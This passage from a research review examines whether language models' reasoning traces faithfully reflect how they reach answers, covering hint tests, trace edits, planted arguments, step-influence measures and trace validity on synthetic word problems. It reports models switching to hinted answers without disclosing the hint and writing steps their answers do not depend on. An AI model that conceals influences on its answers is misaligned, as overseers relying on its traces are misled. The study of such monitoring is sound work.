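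The grader also affects which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the panel method, at 98.9%, but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.90), so 12 models are too few to tell how well the rankings agree.

Young considers both readings defensible and had no human labels to decide between them. Dependence is the better criterion for faithfulness as defined here. The model gave a different answer without the professor's line, so a trace that presents B as independently reached is probably false. Mention is more suitable for monitoring traces for suspicious influences, since a person doing that would want to see the professor's name even if the trace presented it as unimportant.

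It is harder to judge whether a trace relied on a hint, though. In one case from the replication on thirty models, DeepSeek-R1 worked through a contract-law question at length and wrote along the way that it should align with the answer in the metadata. Claude 3 Opus judged that the trace relied on this hint, while Claude Opus 4.8, given the same instructions, judged that the legal analysis would have led to the same option anyway.

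Disagreements like this probably explain part of the confusion over DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues reported that it disclosed the hints it used 39% of the time. In the replication, R1 followed wrong hints far less often and disclosed them far more often. The researchers could not explain why it followed fewer hints. The higher disclosure rate may be due to the choice of judge, since the rate was close to the published 39% when Claude 3 Opus, a model closer in age to the original study, judged the same transcripts.

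*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the companion paper that supplied the 10,276 traces, reports a rate of 74.8% for R1 with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The panel method gives 94.8%. Young suggests that the paper's more explicit hints, a possible update to the hosted model and a broader criterion explain the gap from 39%. The 39% figure applies to one combination of hints, model version and judge, so comparing it with a rate from another study is weak evidence about the models.

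### What the rate leaves out

Comparing models within one study is safer than comparing them across studies. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, disclosure rates in *Lie to Me* ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation. In both the DeepSeek and Qwen families, the newer model had a higher disclosure rate than the older one.

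The disclosure rate covers only runs where the model switched to the hinted answer, and models differ greatly in how often they do so. Qwen3.5-27B switched in 1,308 of 2,490 hinted runs and disclosed the hint's influence in 68.3% of those, leaving about 415 undisclosed switches. Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest disclosure rate but switched only 612 times, leaving about 369 undisclosed. Qwen3.5-27B therefore had more undisclosed switches despite its much higher disclosure rate. Studies that report disclosure rates should also report how often models follow the hints.

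The result also depends on which text the grader reads. Young searched for keywords separately in the traces and in the final responses written for the user. About 87.5% of the traces contained an acknowledgement, compared with 28.6% of the responses. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93.0% and zero. A final response doesn't have to recount everything in the trace, so the gap doesn't prove concealment. But it makes the closed models hard to compare with the open ones, because the replication had only summaries for the newest Claude models and for all the GPT and Gemini models.

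Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, question whether a silent trace is unfaithful in the first place. A trace compresses a very large computation into a few paragraphs, so it has to leave things out, and the hint may be one of them. They call such a trace incomplete rather than unfaithful. If they are right, sampling more traces for the same hinted question should sooner or later produce one that names the hint. They measured this with

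$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of sampled answers that moved to the hint and $c$ the number of those whose traces disclose it. The formula gives the chance that at least one of $k$ traces discloses the hint. With a professor's opinion as the hint, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 0.9 at $k = 16$, while two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With metadata or visual marks as the hint, extra samples made almost no difference. The questions came from general-knowledge and science sets, none of them mathematical.

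A model can score high on faithful@16 even if most of its traces don't mention the hint. If one trace in ten mentions it, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 81%, but a user normally sees only one trace, which usually won't mention the hint. The flat results for metadata and visual marks are more informative because they suggest that some influences almost never appear in the text, however many traces a researcher samples. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a trace can pass on part of the hint's effect without mentioning it, which only edits to the trace or measurements inside the model can reveal.

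A model can also reach a high disclosure rate without any change in how it writes its traces. Luo and colleagues use a second model to delete from the prompt whatever the first trace doesn't credit, and then ask the question again. Only hints that the first trace named can still influence the answer, so the disclosure rate is 100% by construction. This is a sensible way to remove hidden influences, but it works by changing the answers. A simpler remedy, an instruction to ignore the user's opinion, lowered disclosure among the answers that still switched from 22.5% to 1.9% for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 12.0% to zero for Gemma-4-12B.

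### What carries over to mathematics?

Almost all of these figures come from multiple-choice questions, and *Lie to Me* warns that mathematics with free answers may give different results. A model that changes its answer on a four-option question has a fair chance of landing on the hinted option by accident. An AIME problem has a thousand possible answers, so an accidental move to a wrong hinted number is very unlikely unless that number is a common mistake. This makes the test cleaner, and the chance correction hardly matters. Re-solving is still a problem when the hint is right, and perhaps a larger one, since models often solve contest problems on some attempts and not on others.

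In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) tested hints on 100 problems each from AIME, MATH-500 and GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K. They used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, ordinary language models that wrote out steps because they were prompted to. The table shows some of the AIME results as percentages of all responses in the required format.

| Hint | GPT-4o: right | GPT-4o: acknowledged | Gemini: right | Gemini: acknowledged |
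|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | – | 68.5 | – |
| Right answer, from a professor | 47.9 | 4.2 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| Right answer, as leaked data | 70.8 | 3.1 | 92.5 | 5.7 |
| Right answer, as a two-operator expression | 25.5 | 14.3 | 75.3 | 78.1 |
| Wrong answer, from a professor | 18.9 | 2.2 | 62.9 | 25.7 |

The acknowledgement figures include responses that the hint didn't change, so they can only be used to calculate an upper limit on the disclosure rate. GPT-4o answered 17 of 97 AIME problems correctly without a hint and 46 of 96 with the professor's hint, but only 4 of those 96 traces acknowledged the professor. The hint must have produced roughly 29 of the correct answers, so at most about 14% of those 29 came with an acknowledgement. For the leaked data, the limit is about 6%.

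Re-solving can't explain this, because a second attempt without a hint would lose about as many right answers as it gained. These ceilings are therefore better evidence of silent hint-following on mathematics than a raw disclosure rate for correct hints would be. The prompt may have contributed to the silence, since it allowed only steps and a final number in the response, and a remark about a professor fits awkwardly into that format.

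Hints written as expressions gave very different results. The model has to evaluate the expression before it can use the hint, and this work tends to appear in the trace. Gemini acknowledged 78% of the two-operator hints on AIME, but its accuracy rose by only 7 points, so most of those acknowledgements came with answers that the hint had not changed.

Gemini also acknowledged plain hints from a professor much more often when they were wrong. On MATH-500, it acknowledged 48% of wrong hints and 2% of right ones. This looks like the pattern in the replication on thirty models, but the count includes traces that cite the professor only to disagree. GPT-4o acknowledged very few hints of either kind on the mathematics sets. The Gemini figures are less reliable because many of its responses broke the required format. On AIME with wrong hints from a professor, only 35 of 100 responses were usable.

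A more recent experiment combines free-form answers with wrong hints. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma-3-4B on 27 sets of generated problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles and other tasks that a program can check. The model received wrong hints on questions it had first answered correctly, so a switch to the hinted answer can't mean that it solved the problem on the second try. Before training on two kinds of puzzle with a reward for right answers, the model disclosed 20.2% of the hints it followed. Afterward, it disclosed 18.8%. This small drop doesn't support the idea that outcome training raises disclosure, although it did for a time in Anthropic's much larger model.

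Yu and colleagues then added a reward for traces whose steps matter in the order the model wrote them, and disclosure rose to 34.0%. But the extra reward also raised the model's sycophancy score, averaged over the same four kinds of hint, from 0.106 in the untrained model to 0.218. If that score is the share of answers that give in to the hint, the share that followed the hint without disclosing it rose from about 8% to about 14%. Developers of other training methods, including ReFIne, also report disclosure scores as evidence of improvement.

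## Does the answer depend on the written steps?

In the hint test, researchers change the prompt and then examine the trace. They can also change the trace itself to measure causal dependence, the degree to which changing the written steps changes the answer.

In the pens example with the silent hint, a researcher could delete the four-groups derivation and ask for the answer again. The model would probably still output 8, because the teacher's line would remain in the prompt. That result would show that the model could produce the answer without the derivation, but not where the answer came from.

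### Four edits from 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard edits to reasoning traces in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their main model had 175 billion parameters but predated reasoning models, and its traces averaged only four sentences. They sampled 100 traces for each question in eight multiple-choice sets, edited the traces, and asked the model for its most likely answer.

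| Edit | What the researchers do | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the trace after each sentence and ask for the answer | If the answer is already the final one, the later steps didn't decide it |
| Adding a mistake | Replace one sentence with a wrong version and let the model continue from there | If the answer doesn't change, the model may be ignoring the step |
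| Paraphrasing | Reword the opening of the trace and let the model continue | If accuracy falls, the exact wording may carry information that a reader can't see |
| Filler | Replace the whole trace with dots | If accuracy is higher than with no trace, the model may be using the extra tokens for computation it doesn't write down |

The results of the first two edits varied widely across question sets. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the answer with the trace differed from the answer without it more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on three sets of school science questions.

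In one AQuA question, 30% of people own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the task is to find the share of all people who own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, so it was clearly using the altered step. That answer was not among the options, and the model then chose 4.67%.

In the other two edits, dots never raised accuracy, and paraphrasing left it almost unchanged on nearly all the sets. For this model, then, the benefit of the trace seems to have come from its content. That may not hold for later models, whose traces run to thousands of tokens and leave far more room for unwritten computation or coded wording.

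Lanham and colleagues present each edit as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, not as proof that a trace is faithful. A model might depend heavily on its trace and still omit from it a hint that also influenced the answer.

Researchers still use these edits. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies all four to compare traces in different languages, and the ReFIne paper corrupts the planning blocks in ReFIne traces. But edits with the same name can test different things. Zaman and Srivastava replace the whole trace with a single "...", because they found repeated filler less reliable, and count the trace as faithful if the answer changes. Their results can't be compared with those of the 2023 filler test, because they test whether the model needed the trace, whereas the 2023 test measured whether extra tokens help without any content.

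### Planting an argument in a reasoning model

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) apply a stronger edit to reasoning models. They write a flawed argument for a wrong answer and place it at the start of the model's trace, as if the model had written it. The model then continues the trace, usually adds an explanation for the user, and answers. A judge model, OpenAI's o3, identifies each part's "stance", meaning the answer that part of the output supports.

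They compare this run, $o'$, with an ordinary run on the same question, $o$, using two conditions:

- *Stance consistency*, written $\chi$, requires every part of an output to support the same answer. A part may depart from what came before if it explicitly identifies the error that justifies the change. In $o'$, the planted argument counts as the first part.
- *Causal influence*, written $\kappa$, requires the planted argument to have changed something. Either the model's own reasoning or its final answer must have a different stance in $o'$ than in $o$.

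The model is faithful on a question if and only if

$$\chi(o) = 1,\quad \chi(o') = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \kappa(o, o') = 1$$

The benchmark has 7,186 items in seven subjects, including 1,029 mathematical items from GSM8K and MMLU. The researchers score a model only on items where the planted argument disagrees with the model's ordinary reasoning, because an unchanged answer reveals little when the two already agree.

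For the twelve open reasoning models, 49.7% of the scored outputs were unfaithful by this definition. The faithful share was lowest for code, at 24.2%, and mathematics, at 28.1%, compared with 70.2% for legal questions. In mathematics, it ranged from 7.0% for Magistral-Small to 47.9% for Qwen3-32B. Size alone didn't explain the differences between models. Across all subjects, the larger Qwen3 model scored much higher than the smaller one (73.3% against 42.0%), but the larger gpt-oss model scored lower than the smaller one (27.5% against 32.1%).

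Most failures were inconsistencies that came after the planted argument. The gpt-oss models and Magistral-Small often switched immediately to their own reasoning towards a different answer, without identifying the error in the argument. For the Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 models, the inconsistency more often came later, between the trace and the explanation or answer.

Han and colleagues attribute the low scores in mathematics and code to the kind of reasoning these subjects need. One wrong step usually ruins a calculation, so a model must correct it somewhere to reach the right answer, and often does so without comment. A legal argument can lead to several defensible conclusions, so a model can follow the planted one consistently. This explanation is plausible, but the choice of problems may also matter. Current reasoning models solve most GSM8K problems easily, and starting again is easier for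 them than building on someone else's working.

Training also seems to affect faithfulness. In two 7-billion-parameter models, adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the faithful share from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo 3. Reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning lowered MiMo's share only from 59.3% to 58.7%, so the larger drop may depend on combining the two methods or on details of the two training runs.

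### Repaired mistakes

A model that corrects a planted mistake will usually return to its original answer. The 2023 mistake test counts that unchanged answer as a sign that the model ignored the step, even though the model had to use the step to correct it.

The RFEval definition solves only part of this problem. Suppose a researcher plants this text in the pens problem: "12 pens make 4 groups of 3. Each group costs 3 pounds, so the total is 12 pounds." The model's ordinary answer is 8. Applying the two conditions to five possible continuations gives these verdicts:

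| What the model writes next | Consistent | Influenced | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trace accepts 12, and the answer is 12 | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| The trace says that a group costs 2 pounds, not 3, and the answer is 8 | Yes | No | Unfaithful |
| The trace works out 8 without mentioning the mistake, and the answer is 8 | No | No | Unfaithful |
| The trace accepts 12, but the answer is 8 with no explanation | No | Yes | Unfaithful |
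| The trace accepts 12, the explanation then points out the wrong price, and the answer is 8 | Yes | Yes | Faithful |

The definition penalises a model for correcting the mistake early. The model in the second row does what a user would want but fails, while the model in the last row passes because it accepts the wrong total in its trace before making the same correction.

This probably accounts for only a minority of the failures in *RFEval*. An immediate, open repair fails only the influence condition, and Han and colleagues found failures of influence less common than inconsistency after the planted argument. Most of the unfaithful outputs change the answer without explanation, which is a real gap in the text.

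It is less clear that this gap makes the model's own reasoning unfaithful. A student given someone else's bad working might start again without comment and describe the new attempt accurately. A model that breaks with the planted argument at once may be doing the same. A mismatch between the answer in the model's own trace and its final answer is more worrying, because it can't be blamed on the planted text in the same way.

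Researchers can also reduce the effect of repair by cutting a trace short and asking for the answer immediately, which gives the model no room to write a correction. In the 2023 study, the eight question sets ranked in the same order under this edit as under planted mistakes, except that two neighbouring sets swapped places. Repair therefore probably didn't cause the large differences between those sets.

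Another option is to predict how the answer should move. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) propose strict rules for this in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, but they haven't yet published results. An edit may change only one claim and nothing else in the trace, and it must not give away the expected answer. The researchers record which way the answer should move before they ask the model for it. In the pens example, raising the price of a group from 2 to 3 pounds should raise the total. If the total rises, the change is hard to attribute to general confusion caused by strange text.

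However, their design has a weakness as a test of faithfulness. The model that answers from the edited trace must come from a different family than the model that wrote the original, to keep the checks independent. The result therefore shows how well the text supports the answer for another model, but the original model may not have relied on that text.

### Problems that need no trace

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, criticize the four edits because a model that can add 20 and 30 without written steps will give the same answer however a researcher changes those steps. The edits assume that the model needs its trace, but traces raised accuracy only slightly on most of the 2023 question sets. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show whether the model is ignoring its reasoning or has enough information in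 the question to answer without it.

A trace may be accurate even if the model didn't need it to reach the answer. For example, a model might add the tens and units internally and then describe those steps. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still be faithful, but they argue that there is less reason to expect it to be, since a mistake in such reasoning would not affect the answer.

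One reply is to vary the difficulty of the problems. In one experiment, models of several sizes added 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, both with and without writing a trace. The two answers matched more often for larger models and for easier sums. On seven of the eight standard question sets, writing a trace also changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's.

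The larger model may be able to do more of the reasoning without writing it down, so this result does not show that larger models write less faithful traces. A fairer comparison would use problems that the two models solve equally accurately without writing a trace.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect models to need a trace on hard problems. A Transformer, the usual design for a language model, runs a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Nwadike and colleagues argue that a single pass through these layers can't carry out a search whose length depends on the problem. Written steps get around this limit because the model can store an intermediate result in the text and use it in the next pass. AIME problems that require trying several approaches are therefore better than GSM8K problems for testing whether the answer depends on the written steps.

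This argument doesn't show that a model needs every step it writes, or that any particular contest problem exceeds what a large model can do in one pass. A gain in accuracy also doesn't reliably predict how much the answers depend on the trace. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, traces raised accuracy by only 1 percentage point, yet AQuA was the only set where answers depended on the traces more. The traces changed many LogiQA answers, about as often for the worse as for the better. Testing whether an answer changes without the trace is therefore safer than assuming it does because the problem is hard.

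### Consistent outputs and inner computation

Parcalabescu and Frank object more generally that edit tests measure self-consistency, because these tests compare one output with another and not with the process that produced the answer. A model could produce a matching answer and explanation through two separate internal processes, or contradictory answers through the same one.

When they ran existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, the results varied widely from test to test, which is hard to explain if all the tests measure the same property. Their alternative compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. It needs no edits, but they describe it as another measure of self-consistency, one step closer to the model's internals.

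Editing the trace can't establish faithfulness, but it can show cause and effect, because the model computes its answer partly from the trace. If a researcher changes one claim in the trace, holds everything else fixed, and the answer changes reliably, then the text influenced the answer. That influence may or may not come through the meaning that a person reads in the text. Paraphrasing helps to test this because it changes the wording but keeps the meaning.

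Shukla and colleagues accept the distinction and treat their edits as evidence of influence, not proof. Han and colleagues defend edit tests on the practical grounds that a person couldn't understand a complete account of a model's activations. They therefore consider a test based on the text necessary, especially for users who can't see inside the model.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, review several methods that address this objection more directly by examining the model's internals. One alters the model's parameters to remove the information that a step expresses, then checks whether the answer changes. Another draws one graph of the reasoning from the text and a second from the model's internal circuits, then compares them. These methods answer the objection better than edits to the text do, but they require access to the model's weights, which rules out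 most of the strongest models.

### Which steps matter?

Most edit tests produce one result for a whole trace. In a long trace, the answer may depend on only a few steps, so some researchers measure the influence of each step.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compare when a model settles on its answer with when the answer appears in the text. They use the logit lens, a method that converts a model's intermediate activations into probabilities for the next token, to read off the probability of the correct answer at each step. They count the model as committed when this probability is above 0.3, then check whether the trace has stated that answer yet.

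The two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps, averaged over nine open models and seven benchmarks. On MATH-500, agreement ranged from 52.6% for Gemma 3 27B to 73.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Agreement for a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was 61.4%, close to the 62.7% for its base model, Qwen2.5-32B.

The most common mismatch, at 58.0% of those detected, was a step during which the internal signal hardly changed. Li and colleagues call these steps "confabulated" and interpret most of them as text written after the model had settled on its answer. The label doesn't mean the steps are false. Many steps also fit more than one category.

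They tested this interpretation by editing steps that fit only the "confabulated" category. Replacing the text of these steps changed accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered accuracy more. Cutting the trace at such a step left accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. Position may explain part of this 7.8-point gap, since steps written after commitment tend to come late and cutting there preserves more of the trace. The replacement test is better evidence because it compares nearby steps.

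The timing figures are rougher because the lens tracks only the correct answer, so a model that has settled on a wrong one looks undecided. A short answer such as 8 can also appear in the working long before the model concludes it. To check the lens, the researchers removed the direction in the activations that corresponds to the answer. This changed whether Qwen2.5-7B was right in up to 23% of the MATH-500 cases, which suggests the signal has some effect on the output. But that figure is the largest effect from several strengths of the edit.

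They also found that timing agreement tended to be lower where traces helped accuracy most ($r = -0.42$ over 35 model-benchmark pairs). This correlation was largely due to one benchmark of planning problems, so it may not hold for mathematics. If it does, choosing problems that need a trace won't guarantee that the trace shows when the model found the answer.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) describes three ways to find the sentences with the most influence:

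- *Resampling.* The researchers let the model finish its trace 100 times after a given sentence, and compare the answers with those it reaches after a sentence with a different meaning.
- *Attention patterns.* They look for sentences to which the model pays unusually high attention throughout the rest of the trace.
- *Blocked attention.* They stop later text from attending to one sentence and measure the effect on each sentence that follows.

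Resampling deals with the repair problem by letting the model recover from the changed sentence and measuring how often it does. A sentence scores high only if changing it still affects the answer after the model has had a chance to recover.

The most influential sentences were typically those that set out a plan or backtracked from an earlier step. Backtracking includes the "wait, that's wrong" turns that people often call "aha" moments, so at least some of these seem to have real effects. But this is a general tendency, and it doesn't show that every "wait" marks a real change of direction, since a model can write the word as a stock phrase. To test whether a particular "wait" had an effect, a researcher would have to resample from that sentence.

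All these tests use a trace that the model has already learned to write. Training a model on shuffled traces instead tests what it can learn from them.

### Separating stated from unstated dependence

A step may influence a later one even if the trace contains no reason for it to. Liu and colleagues measure how much of a model's dependence on its earlier steps has no stated reason. They first work out which steps should matter mathematically, then measure which ones affect the model's predictions.

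For the first part, they split the response into steps and give it to another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. For each step, this model picks the smallest set of earlier steps that, together with the problem, is enough to derive that step. This set is called the step's support, and the links from supporting steps to supported ones form a graph. The final answer has a support set too.

For the second part, they run the original model over the response again and record its probabilities for every next token. They do this with three different amounts of context:

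1. the problem and all the earlier steps;
2. the problem and only the supporting steps;
3. the problem alone.

In each case the model also sees the part of the current step that comes before the token. Write $q$ for the problem, $a_{<i}$ for all the steps before step $i$, $\sigma_i$ for the supporting ones, and $a_{i,<t}$ for the tokens of step $i$ before token $t$. Two sums then compare neighbouring contexts:

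$$D_{1,i} = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid q, a_{<i}, a_{i,<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid q, \sigma_i, a_{i,<t})\big)$$

$$D_{2,i} = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid q, \sigma_i, a_{i,<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid q, a_{i,<t})\big)$$

Each KL divergence measures how much the predictions change between the two contexts, so $D_{1,i}$ is the effect of earlier steps outside the support, and $D_{2,i}$ is the effect of the support itself. Adding each of them up over all the steps and the final answer gives $D_1$ and $D_2$, and the total dependence is $D = D_1 + D_2$. The unfaithfulness of the response is

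$$\text{Unfaith} = \frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2} = \frac{D_1}{D}$$

The same ratio for the final answer alone gives an answer-level score.

The clean pens trace has three steps. The values here are invented to show the calculation:

| Part of the response | Support | $D_1$ | $D_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: 12 pens make 4 groups of 3 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2: each group costs 2 pounds | None | 0.5 | 0 |
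| Step 3: 4 × 2 = 8 | Steps 1 and 2 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Answer: 8 | Step 3 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Total | | 0.6 | 9.4 |

Nothing comes before step 1, so both its values are zero. The price in step 2 comes straight from the problem, so the step needs no support. But step 1 mentions groups, which makes a sentence about the price of a group more likely, and $D_1$ includes this effect. Step 3 uses all the earlier steps, so it has no unsupported dependence. The response scores 0.6/10, or 0.06, and the answer scores 0.1/3.2, or 0.031.

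Step 2 also shows that $D_1$ measures more than concealment. The first step influenced what came next, as happens in any piece of writing, but it hid nothing a reader would need to know. An ordinary response on MATH scores about 0.18, and some of that is probably harmless dependence of this sort.

### Checking the score with a hidden answer

Liu and colleagues tested whether a hidden influence changes the score. They collected a model's ordinary answers, then gave it each problem again, adding that an expert had confirmed its original answer and telling it not to reveal this. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on MATH, the answer-level score rose from 0.031 to 0.050, but the score for the whole response didn't rise. On Omni-MATH-2, a revised version of Omni-MATH, the answer-level score rose from 0.029 to 0.062.

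When they secretly supplied an outline of the steps instead, the score for the whole response rose from 0.177 to 0.189, and the answer-level score stayed close to its original value, at 0.034. So the score rose roughly where the hidden help should have affected it. In one example about the area of a circle, the model gave a valid four-step solution with the same graph in every condition, but the answer-level score was almost zero without the hidden answer and 0.125 with it.

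But the score could also rise because the hidden answer makes the supporting steps less useful, since the model can already predict the answer without them. The hidden answer is part of the prompt, so it is presumably in all three contexts, and in that case neither $D_1$ nor $D_2$ directly measures dependence on it. In the pens example, suppose $D_2$ for the answer falls from 3.1 to 1.9 while $D_1$ stays at 0.1. The score rises from 0.031 to 0.050, the same change as on MATH, although dependence on unsupported steps hasn't increased. Comparing $D_1$ and $D_2$ separately with and without the hidden answer would show which of them changed.

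The result also comes from instruction-tuned models, not reasoning models, and the prompt required numbered steps with separate fields for the goal, reasoning and result. Without this format, the answer-level score on MATH still rose, from 0.092 to 0.185, but it started about three times as high as with the format, so scores from different formats aren't comparable. The model used to build the graph mattered less. Graphs from GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed closely with those from DeepSeek V4 Pro and gave similar scores.

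### Uncertainty and correctness

Answers with a higher answer-level score tended to be more uncertain. The researchers measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's predictions for the answer, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability. The rank correlation was 0.64 for the main model on MATH, and between 0.33 and 0.80 across all models and datasets. The score for the whole response had almost no correlation with uncertainty about the answer (0.04 on MATH).

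Some of this correlation may come from how $D_1$ is defined. If a model is almost certain of its answer when given only the supporting steps, adding the other steps can hardly change its predictions, so $D_1$ stays close to zero. An uncertain model's predictions can change more. The correlation therefore doesn't show that hidden dependence causes uncertainty, or that uncertainty leads a model to rely on unsupported steps.

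The link with correctness was much weaker. The researchers measured it with Cliff's $\delta$, the chance that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random right one, minus the chance of the reverse. For the answer-level score on MATH, $\delta$ was −0.12 for Qwen3-30B and +0.20 for the smaller Qwen3-4B, so the effect ran in opposite directions in the two models.

When unfaithfulness was measured over the whole response, wrong answers scored slightly higher than correct ones in every model tested on the two mathematical sets, with $\delta$ between 0.14 and 0.22. On general questions that combine facts from several documents, correct answers scored higher in three of the four models tested. Even in mathematics, the difference is too small to identify wrong answers reliably.

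The graph also shows which steps have no chain of support connecting them to the answer. Removing these steps and asking for the answer again changed accuracy on the mathematical sets by at most 0.23 percentage points. Like the replacement test by Li and colleagues, this suggests that a model can write a good deal of text that its final answer doesn't depend on.

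## Is the trace a valid derivation of the answer?

A test of causal dependence doesn't check whether the mathematics is correct, because an answer can depend heavily on a wrong step. A test of faithfulness doesn't check this either, because a valid trace can be unfaithful and a faithful trace can contain errors, as in the pens example.

A mathematician can check validity by reading the trace, but programs can't usually follow mathematics written in ordinary language.

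### Word problems that a program can check

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using iGSM, a collection of artificial school word problems. The program that generates each problem also records how its quantities depend on one another, so a checker can compare every step of a trace with that record.

One of their problems goes roughly like this. Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses. How many organs does a salt marsh have? All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts.

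| Step | Quantity | Computed from | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ilea per manatee | Given | 18 |
| 2 | Manatees per marsh | Step 1, plus 3 | 21 |
| 3 | Salivary glands per manatee | Step 2 | 21 |
| 4 | Organs per manatee | Steps 1 and 3 | 39, so 16 |
| 5 | Organs per marsh | Steps 2 and 4 | 336, so 14 |

The third column is the problem's dependency graph in table form. The walruses are missing because the answer doesn't depend on them. The problem never states the quantities in steps 4 and 5, so the solver has to work out that an organ total means ilea plus salivary glands.

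A trace is valid if it passes four checks:

1. Every name it uses has a definition in an earlier step.
2. Each step uses exactly the inputs that the dependency graph prescribes.
3. The arithmetic is right modulo 23.
4. The last step defines the quantity in the question.

The second check catches errors that a reader could easily miss. In step 4, for example, a model might add the 18 ilea to the 21 manatees in the marsh instead of the 21 salivary glands. The sum would still be 16 and the final answer 14, but the step would be invalid because it uses the wrong quantity.

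Puduppully and colleagues trained small models, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on problems that need up to 15 operations (the manatee problem needs five). Every training trace was valid and had no unnecessary steps. They then tested the main model on 4,096 new problems at each difficulty level, including levels harder than any in training.

At 15 operations, only 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23, the hardest level. At that level, just over half of the invalid traces that accompanied correct answers (384 of 750) parsed, used only names they had defined, and contained no arithmetic errors. Their faults could be found only by comparing them with the problem.

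In nearly all of those 384 traces, a step used the wrong inputs. Most often the mistake made no difference because the wrong input, or the result, happened to have the right value. In 119 traces, a later multiplication by zero cancelled the error. Zeros are common in iGSM, and a model that always answered 0 would score about 15%. Errors therefore have more chances to cancel in iGSM than in ordinary arithmetic, so the 31.6% may not apply to other kinds of problem.

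The figure was stable across training runs: a second run gave 32%, and one with twice as much training gave 29%. But all the runs fell well short of the results iGSM's creators reported for the same recipe. On problems with 23 operations, the main model gave a correct answer with a valid trace 39.7% of the time, compared with 76.8% in the original work. A better-trained model might show a smaller gap between answer accuracy and trace validity.

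The checker also misses some errors because it doesn't check how a step combines its inputs. At 20 operations, 132 traces passed all four checks but ended in a wrong answer. In 124 of them, the last step used the right quantities but multiplied the wrong pairs.

### Training on broken traces

In a second set of experiments, the researchers damaged the traces in the training data and measured how many answers the resulting models got right.

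| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Taken from another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model trained on other problems' traces never wrote a valid one. Asked how many bones a shark has, it wrote three steps about canned peas and canned broth, then correctly answered 11. Its overall accuracy was 82%, compared with 88% for the model that wrote no trace. More than half of the test problems in that column need five operations or fewer, and these models can solve nearly all such problems without written working. The unrelated traces did not help on longer problems.

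The shuffled traces are better evidence that a trace can be useful without being valid. The researchers made them by randomly reordering the tokens in the opening sentences. The 10% condition scrambled 21% of the tokens because it had to scramble whole sentences. No trace from this model passed the checker, but that follows from the design, since the scrambled opening can't be parsed even though the rest of the trace may be readable. With 30% of the sentences shuffled, the model still answered 75% of the 15-operation problems correctly, compared with 25% for the model without traces, so the partly scrambled text clearly helped.

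Models trained on iGSM tend to compute only the quantities needed to answer the question, which the benchmark's creators took as a sign that the models plan ahead. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity, and the share of its traces without unnecessary steps fell from 99.9% to 40.2% on problems with 15 operations. They also changed the final question in familiar problems and gave them to the original model, which sometimes continued working towards the old question. It did so in 3.7% of correctly answered problems with 20 operations, compared with 0.4% for the usual question, and in 9.6% when the problems contained more irrelevant facts. The model still left out most of what it didn't need, so the result weakens the evidence for planning but doesn't rule planning out.

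Puduppully and colleagues advise against extrapolating directly to the strongest systems, because their models are tiny and their problems synthetic. They didn't measure faithfulness, and an invalid trace doesn't show that the model did no useful reasoning internally. Their main point is that traces reliable on familiar problems may become unreliable on harder ones, even when nothing in training rewards concealment.

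### Finding the first error in ordinary mathematics

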